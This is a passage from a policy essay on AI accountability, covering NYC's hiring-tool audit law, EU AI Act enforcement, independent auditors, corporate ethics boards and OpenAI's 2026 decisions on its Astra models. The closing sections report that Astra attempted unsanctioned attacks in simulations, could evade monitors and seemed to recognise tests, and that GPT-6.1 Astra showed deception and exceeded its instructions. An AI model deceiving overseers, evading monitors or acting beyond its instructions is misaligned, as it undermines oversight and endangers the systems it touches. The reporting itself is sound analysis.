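Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one may have to audit it, depending on how each describes its own procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit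 can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These accounts rely on the auditors' memories, and Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results. But the deterrence condition would predict selective publication.

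The law has had some effect. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they knew to be public by early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The sample is small and probably makes the tools look better than they are, but researchers had no such evidence about hiring tools before the law.

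### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

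Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had already published an audit. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department missed problems in documents it had, but it doesn't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

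The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. It received only two about hiring tools in the period that the Comptroller reviewed, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that one test caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer it was about. Even a working helpline would depend on applicants knowing that a tool has scored them and that the law covers it.

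DCWP had already explained some of its difficulties to the City Council. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city administration behind the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). This is a reasonable defence of the department's staff, but it also means the city created a duty for thousands of employers without paying anyone to check that they complied.

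In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said that its resources were limited and that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had waited for complaints, so it was unlikely to have found such evidence. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints, and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on these audits, report that DCWP declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Those steps would probably have raised *p* the most.

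Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without amending the law.

### A larger department with other priorities

The department has changed considerably since then. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, gave the department's fiscal 2027 budget as about $78.5 million and its authorised headcount as 561, the highest ever, although only 409 of those posts were filled. The cases he listed from 2026 concerned delivery workers' pay, junk fees, fair scheduling and other matters, but none was brought under Local Law 144.

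More recent signs point towards tougher enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out a strategy in an autumn speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division at the department and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A law firm has a commercial reason to emphasise legal risk, but if clients follow the advice, the department's reputation will have raised compliance before it has brought a case.

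New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill, introduced in May 2026, would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. The state attorney general has set up a unit to protect residents from harms caused by AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). These measures add capacity, but none has yet led to a penalty for an employer that hid a biased tool.

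### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's AI Office has a much shorter record. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They must judge the work of companies with thousands of employees, but they can concentrate on a few of the most capable models, while DCWP must monitor employers across a whole city.

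On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier approach had been very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

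As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or formal finding of a breach against a model provider. It was still gathering information, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents.

The Office has also opened two complaint channels, which could raise *p* without a large staff. One is for whistleblowers, and the other is for companies that build on general-purpose models. A hiring-tool developer, for example, could report a model provider that had supplied inadequate documentation. The developer can notice such a failure much more easily than a job applicant can, although it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

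National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will oversee most hiring tools. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on their progress. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market supervision. More may have done so since, and the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives the rest some time. But a state that has not named a point of contact has probably not trained many investigators either.

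### Checking what developers declare

Even a well-staffed regulator has to find out what happened inside a company, and much of the AI Act relies on what providers tell the Commission. A provider calculates how much computing power it used to train a model, which largely determines whether the stricter rules apply. It then runs the safety tests, decides how demanding they are, and reports the results.

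Wright and colleagues draw on research into pollution and other fields to identify several ways companies respond to rules of this kind. A company may avoid running a test whose result could be used against it, run the test but release only good results, or adjust the measurements. A regulator that punishes companies for the problems they report can make all three more attractive, which is a reason to penalise companies more heavily for concealing problems than for reporting them.

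Signatories of a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories included the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

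The other main proposal is to give the job to independent auditors, as New York City's Local Law 144 does and as the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress would do for frontier models. Several auditors can work at once, which would ease the shortage of public staff. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the New York rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors normally have direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software.

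Developers reasonably object to wider access because an outsider who can examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could leak them, and a security failure at an auditor could expose several companies at once. These risks are a good reason for auditors to work under supervision on the developer's premises and computers, but a weaker reason to refuse them access, since developers already let many of their own staff work with their models.

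Auditors may hesitate to fail whoever pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

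Legislators could copy most of this for AI by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because an inspector can measure the gas leaving a chimney again and compare it with a limit, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Verification is therefore likely to work best at first for factual claims, such as how much computing power a developer used, whether it ran the tests it described and whether it reported every serious incident. An auditor who certified that a model was "safe" would promise much more, and a regulator that relied on the certificate might look less closely.

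### Whether it is too early to judge

Supporters of the AI Act can reasonably reply that new laws start slowly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. France's regulator fined Google €50 million the following January, but Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta did not come until May 2023. An assessment of the GDPR after four months would have missed nearly all of its important cases.

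Large fines don't guarantee better conduct, but researchers have directly measured some of the GDPR's effects on it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they used for services such as advertising, many of which handle visitors' personal data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising companies, which regulators scrutinised most.

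The study covers only the first months and one kind of behaviour, so it can't show how well the GDPR works today. But it suggests that companies may comply because they expect enforcement, then relax where none comes. If so, slow enforcement can weaken compliance even if the big cases arrive eventually, and the AI Office would do well to act visibly on some of the answers to its August requests while providers are still unsure how strict it will be.

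The Office has one advantage over the privacy regulators who enforced the GDPR. They had millions of websites to watch, whereas only a small number of companies train frontier models, so the Office can watch each one closely. Hiring tools are harder to monitor because thousands of employers use them, and most of those employers will never be inspected. Local Law 144 has also been in force too long for a slow start to explain its results. If a national authority takes on the AI Act's hiring rules in December 2027 with a helpline and no investigators, its results will probably be similar.

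## The case for internal boards that can stop a project

Regulators learn most of what they know about an AI system from the company that built it, often after the product is on sale. The company's staff can read the test results as they arrive and question the engineers who ran the tests. Supporters of internal boards want people inside or close to the company to use that knowledge to examine a project, and to have the authority to stop it before it reaches the public.

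### What insiders can do earlier

An internal ethics board can object to a model in the first week of internal testing, a stage the EU AI Act largely exempts. A company's directors can also create such a board at their next meeting, without a statute.

A board can also set a stricter standard than the law does. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, but a board at a hiring tool's developer could refuse to sell the tool until engineers had found out why it marked women down.

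Some problems are easier to raise in private. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A board could take the engineer's report to the company's directors without publishing details that might help somebody misuse the model.

Although a chief executive could in principle do all of this without a board, the people who run a project usually have a launch date to meet, and it helps to involve someone who doesn't. Schuett and colleagues think boards mostly support or duplicate work that others in the company already do. They recommend a board as an extra layer of defence, but warn that other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

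### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The stronger option usually requires the company to spend money or time, or to give up control. This probably helps explain why they could name only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

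An internal board might advise the directors, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. It has more influence if it oversees releases, because the company can still keep a faulty model from the public at that point. Releases then have to wait for the board, and its members must know enough to challenge the developers' own tests. An advisory board avoids most of the delay, but directors who care mainly about profit can ignore its advice.

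An ethics board can be internal or external. Employees on an internal committee know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can disband the committee or damage their careers. An external board is a separate legal entity that can sign a contract binding the company, and its members don't need promotions from the managers they criticise. But it may learn about problems more slowly, and it depends heavily on what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up so much control.

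Whoever chooses a board's members can influence its decisions years later. A board that fills its own vacancies is harder for the company to control, but if the first members are badly chosen, they will pick their own successors. Members also need time. Axon, which makes tasers, held two official meetings a year with its former ethics board and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. On that schedule, a board can discuss a policy but can hardly check a model's test results. Full-time members could check them, but they cost more, and people with the right expertise are scarce and usually have other jobs.

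A board's voting rules matter when its members disagree. Suppose that a board of ten needs a two-thirds majority, or seven votes, to act. If the company can release a product unless the board votes to stop it, four members who favour the release can prevent the board from intervening. If the company needs the board's approval first, any four members can block the release by voting against it. The second rule makes the board much stronger, at the risk that a minority will delay a harmless product. The board also needs the right to call its own meetings, since otherwise the company can exclude it in an emergency by not calling one.

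Finally, a company that funds its board year by year can threaten to cut next year's budget. Meta instead funded the Oversight Board several years ahead through a trust, and the board had about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote. With enough money, a board can also commission its own audits. Without them, it relies mostly on what management provides, which may omit bad news or bury it in a long document. The extra audits may repeat work the company has already paid for, though.

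### What makes a decision binding

A company can call a board's decisions binding and still have several ways to avoid them. The simplest is to replace the members. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case.

A veto also covers only the projects that reach the board. If the rules require review of "major" releases and managers decide which releases are major, they can release a risky model as a minor update. A rule that set a specific trigger for review, such as a certain score on a test of hacking ability, would give managers less discretion. It would also need to cover internal use, or the board would lose the advantage of seeing a model early.

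A company's contract with an external ethics board might let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same majority as the board did. Even without such a clause, Schuett and colleagues argue, the worst legal consequence for a company that defies the board is liability for breach of contract. The company may then accept the penalty as a cost of going ahead, as it might a small fine. An internal committee usually has no legal remedy. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and a company that competes for scarce researchers may fear that other employees will resign too.

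In the amended trust agreement on the Oversight Board's website (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. This wording sounds weaker than an obligation, but anyone can read it and complain when Meta departs from it. The promise applies to decisions about particular posts and would not let the board stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

### Algorithm review boards in finance and health

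Less famous organisations have given their boards more power over products. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, mostly with practitioners rather than executives. Eight interviewees worked at organisations with a committee that reviewed algorithms, including all four from the health sector and both from financial companies.

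| Sector | What the board reviewed | How it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (two boards) | Every model, more closely where risk was higher | Consensus |
| Health | Every model | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Every model | Decision by the co-chairs |
| Health | Models that developers submitted during development | No power to decide |
| Government | Depended on the risk | No power to decide |
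| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |

Five of the eight boards could therefore stop a project, and all five were in finance or health. The risk officers who ran the two finance boards served on them as part of their jobs. Most of the other boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said the volunteers struggled to finish reviews on time because their main jobs came first.

Review could be fast in finance, where a low-risk model might get approval almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. One health interviewee described a process that could last more than a year for a tool that worked with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A review that long would be impossible for a frontier developer that releases a new model every few weeks, but a hospital might reasonably accept it for software that affects treatment.

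Ten interviewees said that governance worked when it fitted into the organisation's existing procedures, such as a bank's risk management. Six mentioned support from senior leaders, which one person summed up roughly as "If your boss cares, you care." The most common obstacle, mentioned by 13 of the 17, was tension with profit. Several complained that others saw review as friction that lost the company money. Six had trouble enforcing responsibility, especially where the board could not refuse a project.

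Hadley and colleagues conclude that such boards are among the more effective kinds of internal governance. They base this on interviews with people who do the work. They did not measure whether any product became safer, and the organisations hardly knew either. Some boards counted reviews or overdue findings. One financial company measured success by the absence of public failures, but a company with no board could also avoid these by luck. This uncertainty can harm the boards, because when a company starts cutting jobs, their staff have little evidence that they prevented failures.

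Banks and hospitals were also regulated long before they adopted AI, so their experience may not transfer to a young technology company. The study's only board in the technology sector had no power to decide anything.

### Research ethics boards

Universities and hospitals have worked for decades with boards they can't ignore. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule require an institutional review board to approve most federally funded research on human subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for clinical trials. A board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

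The Common Rule also allows a university's officials to cancel a study that the board has approved, but not to approve one that it has refused. An institution that breaks the rules can lose permission to do the research. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. The university's review board had approved that study, so legal authority did not ensure a careful review, but it did make the university accountable for the failure.

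Sending every model to an existing research ethics board would not give AI companies enough oversight. None of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees thought these boards were enough to govern AI. They pointed out that industry often falls outside the boards' scope, that many data projects are exempt, and that the boards are not designed to monitor a system over the long term. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board that followed this rule could protect the volunteers who helped test a hiring tool, but it would not consider the applicants the tool later rejected.

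Legislators could still copy the rule on overrides by requiring frontier developers to maintain a review board and forbidding executives to release a model that the board had refused. Companies would object to the delay, as researchers often do, and legislators would have to decide which projects needed approval. AI companies created the boards that now review them, so the companies write most of the rules.

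### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board of directors set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Critics objected that Altman would be reviewing his own company's decisions. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent of management, without Altman. Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would be the chair. The other members would be Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

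Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee oversees launches together with the full board and can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee became part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. Commitments to two state attorneys general backed the committee's power to halt a release.

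OpenAI's committee can act on a particular model before its public release, which is close to the strongest option in Schuett and colleagues' list of responsibilities. Its independence is weaker. All four members were already OpenAI directors, and at the time of the restructuring all but Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company, whose meetings he could attend as an observer. The other three had to judge whether to delay products while also overseeing the business that sold them. OpenAI can answer that directors routinely face such conflicts on audit committees, and that people who know the company's plans can ask better questions. But a committee that hears about the evaluations mainly from management has a limited view of what the tests left out.

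Outsiders also know little about how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Although confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details of a dangerous capability, it is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of releases the committee has delayed.

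### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Schuett and colleagues suggested in passing that a company might let its ethics board appoint some of its directors. Anthropic gave a similar power to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic, the trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company, and none has a financial stake in it. A special class of stock, Class T, lets them elect directors but gives them no share of the profits.

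The trustees can't veto a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing for an initial public offering (IPO) explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They can advise the company's leaders, but if the leaders ignore them, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some directors and hope the new ones act. That could change the company's direction over a year, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a release planned for the following week.

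The IPO filing, which Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026, also revealed limits on the trust's power over the board. A few days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) had reported that the trust chose four of the seven directors. But according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects only three, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trust's three directors wanted to block a release and the shareholders' three wanted to proceed, the seventh would decide.

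The seven co-founders dominate the shareholders' side through a company they own jointly. It holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute this vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast it, it follows the split among the ordinary shares. The Class F share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust may therefore become more powerful as founders leave.

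The trust's power to elect a majority of the board has also helped a founder gain a say in choosing the director who would complete that majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that because of this power, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on that committee.

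The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists both among the directors elected by the trust, so the trust's appointees can directly see how the company manages risk. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly complains that the trust itself looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

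For years critics also complained that they couldn't tell what the trust could do, because Anthropic had not published the agreement governing it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who had advised the company, disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether a trust that stockholders could rewrite had much power over them. On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement.

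The company's lawyers had defended the stockholders' power as a failsafe against the trustees. Their concern is reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions. Schuett and colleagues likewise thought a powerful board would need oversight. But outsiders could not judge whether the failsafe was too easy to use without knowing the size of the majority it required.

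Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to the October filing, so the criticism that the trust agreement was unpublished was fair only until 26 October 2026. But the filing did not settle the argument about power. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a special class of voting stock, side with them.

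Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that its founders are, in the filing's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that the trustees are independent enough to balance profit and public benefit. It protects the company from investors who might want faster releases, because holders of ordinary shares can rarely outvote the founders, but it gives much less protection against the founders' own mistakes. Readers' trust in the founders will determine whether they see the 50.1% vote as a safeguard or as the main defect.

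The trustees' independence also has a practical weakness. They own no stake in Anthropic, but they can leave to work there. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

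Control over votes doesn't remove the need for money either. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic would probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors to be patient while it burned through billions of dollars. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. A trustee or director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider those targets, even though Google's shares generally carry no vote.

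## What boards and companies did when safety had a cost

An ethics board's independence matters when the board objects to something executives want to sell, especially if a competitor is about to sell something similar. Since 2019, disputes over such bodies have become public at Google, Axon and OpenAI. The bodies ranged from a purely advisory council to a board of directors that could dismiss the chief executive.

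### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss subjects such as facial recognition at four meetings that year. The council could advise Google but could not stop a project. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One of the other members withdrew. Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had met.

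This dispute was about who should sit on the council, so it does not show whether the members would have opposed a profitable product. It does illustrate how little protection an advisory body has. The rules that Schuett and colleagues proposed for removing individual members would not have helped, because Google's management dissolved the whole council at once.

### Axon's Taser drones

Axon's ethics board persuaded the company to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board could only advise, but Axon had promised to consult it.

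In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible study would need.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan. Axon would develop Taser drones to be kept ready inside schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to help detect an attack. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

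Nine of the 12 members resigned. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, reports that Smith paused the project on 5 June, the day before the nine published their statement. Public criticism and the resignations together led Smith to pause the project, which the vote had not done.

But the members could use that threat only once. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents, and in July 2023 it bought a drone maker. In September 2023 it told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale. The board's earlier success did not last. The Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras in December 2025 that compared people's faces with a watch list.

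### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more power than Axon's advisers. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

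Safety may not have been the reason OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In either case, the directors were not trying to block a particular product.

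Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI is evidence that a board's legal power has limits. The directors were entitled to dismiss him, but they needed the employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computers. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. The board might have kept more support if it had explained its reasons and prepared Microsoft for the news, so the reversal doesn't prove that a board must always lose such a dispute.

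### The slowing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back models twice in 2026, and under its published rules both decisions belonged to management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, updated in April 2025, gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers to these rules.

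On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

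The framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but only by release for models at the lower High level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber risk.

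OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says securing the research environments brought "great cost and delays". The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring a model's work added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the model.

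On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions. This restriction had a downside for the public too, because it kept some businesses and agencies from using the model to find flaws in their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports.

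A threshold OpenAI had written in advance therefore appears to have changed the company's actions, despite the expense. But OpenAI also ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The test results were encouraging. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task, the previous model attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

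OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so these attacks may not predict its behaviour in real use. They are still a reason to doubt that a developer's own tests are enough, and the public learned of them more than three weeks after the model's release.

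In its announcements, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or body that decided to slow Astra or release it. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated would have made these decisions. The safety committee may have reviewed them, but OpenAI has not said that it did. The slowdown may not have been entirely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

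### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

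The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it gave up a launch and some time but not its whole investment.

Sceptics could suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson acknowledges this but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so a stunt would have been a risky way to attract them. OpenAI was also under pressure from politicians, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. The company may well have had several reasons, but that doesn't make the decision wrong.

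OpenAI's public statements don't show who made this decision either. Jain announced it but may not have made it, and the statements don't mention a vote by the safety committee. OpenAI did not publish the model's score or the score it needed, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether a rule required management to stop.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports Jackson's argument that no private company should make this decision alone. A carmaker that sold such a car could face a compulsory recall,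 but a US developer that released GPT-6.1 Astra would have faced no regulator with a general power to withdraw it.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

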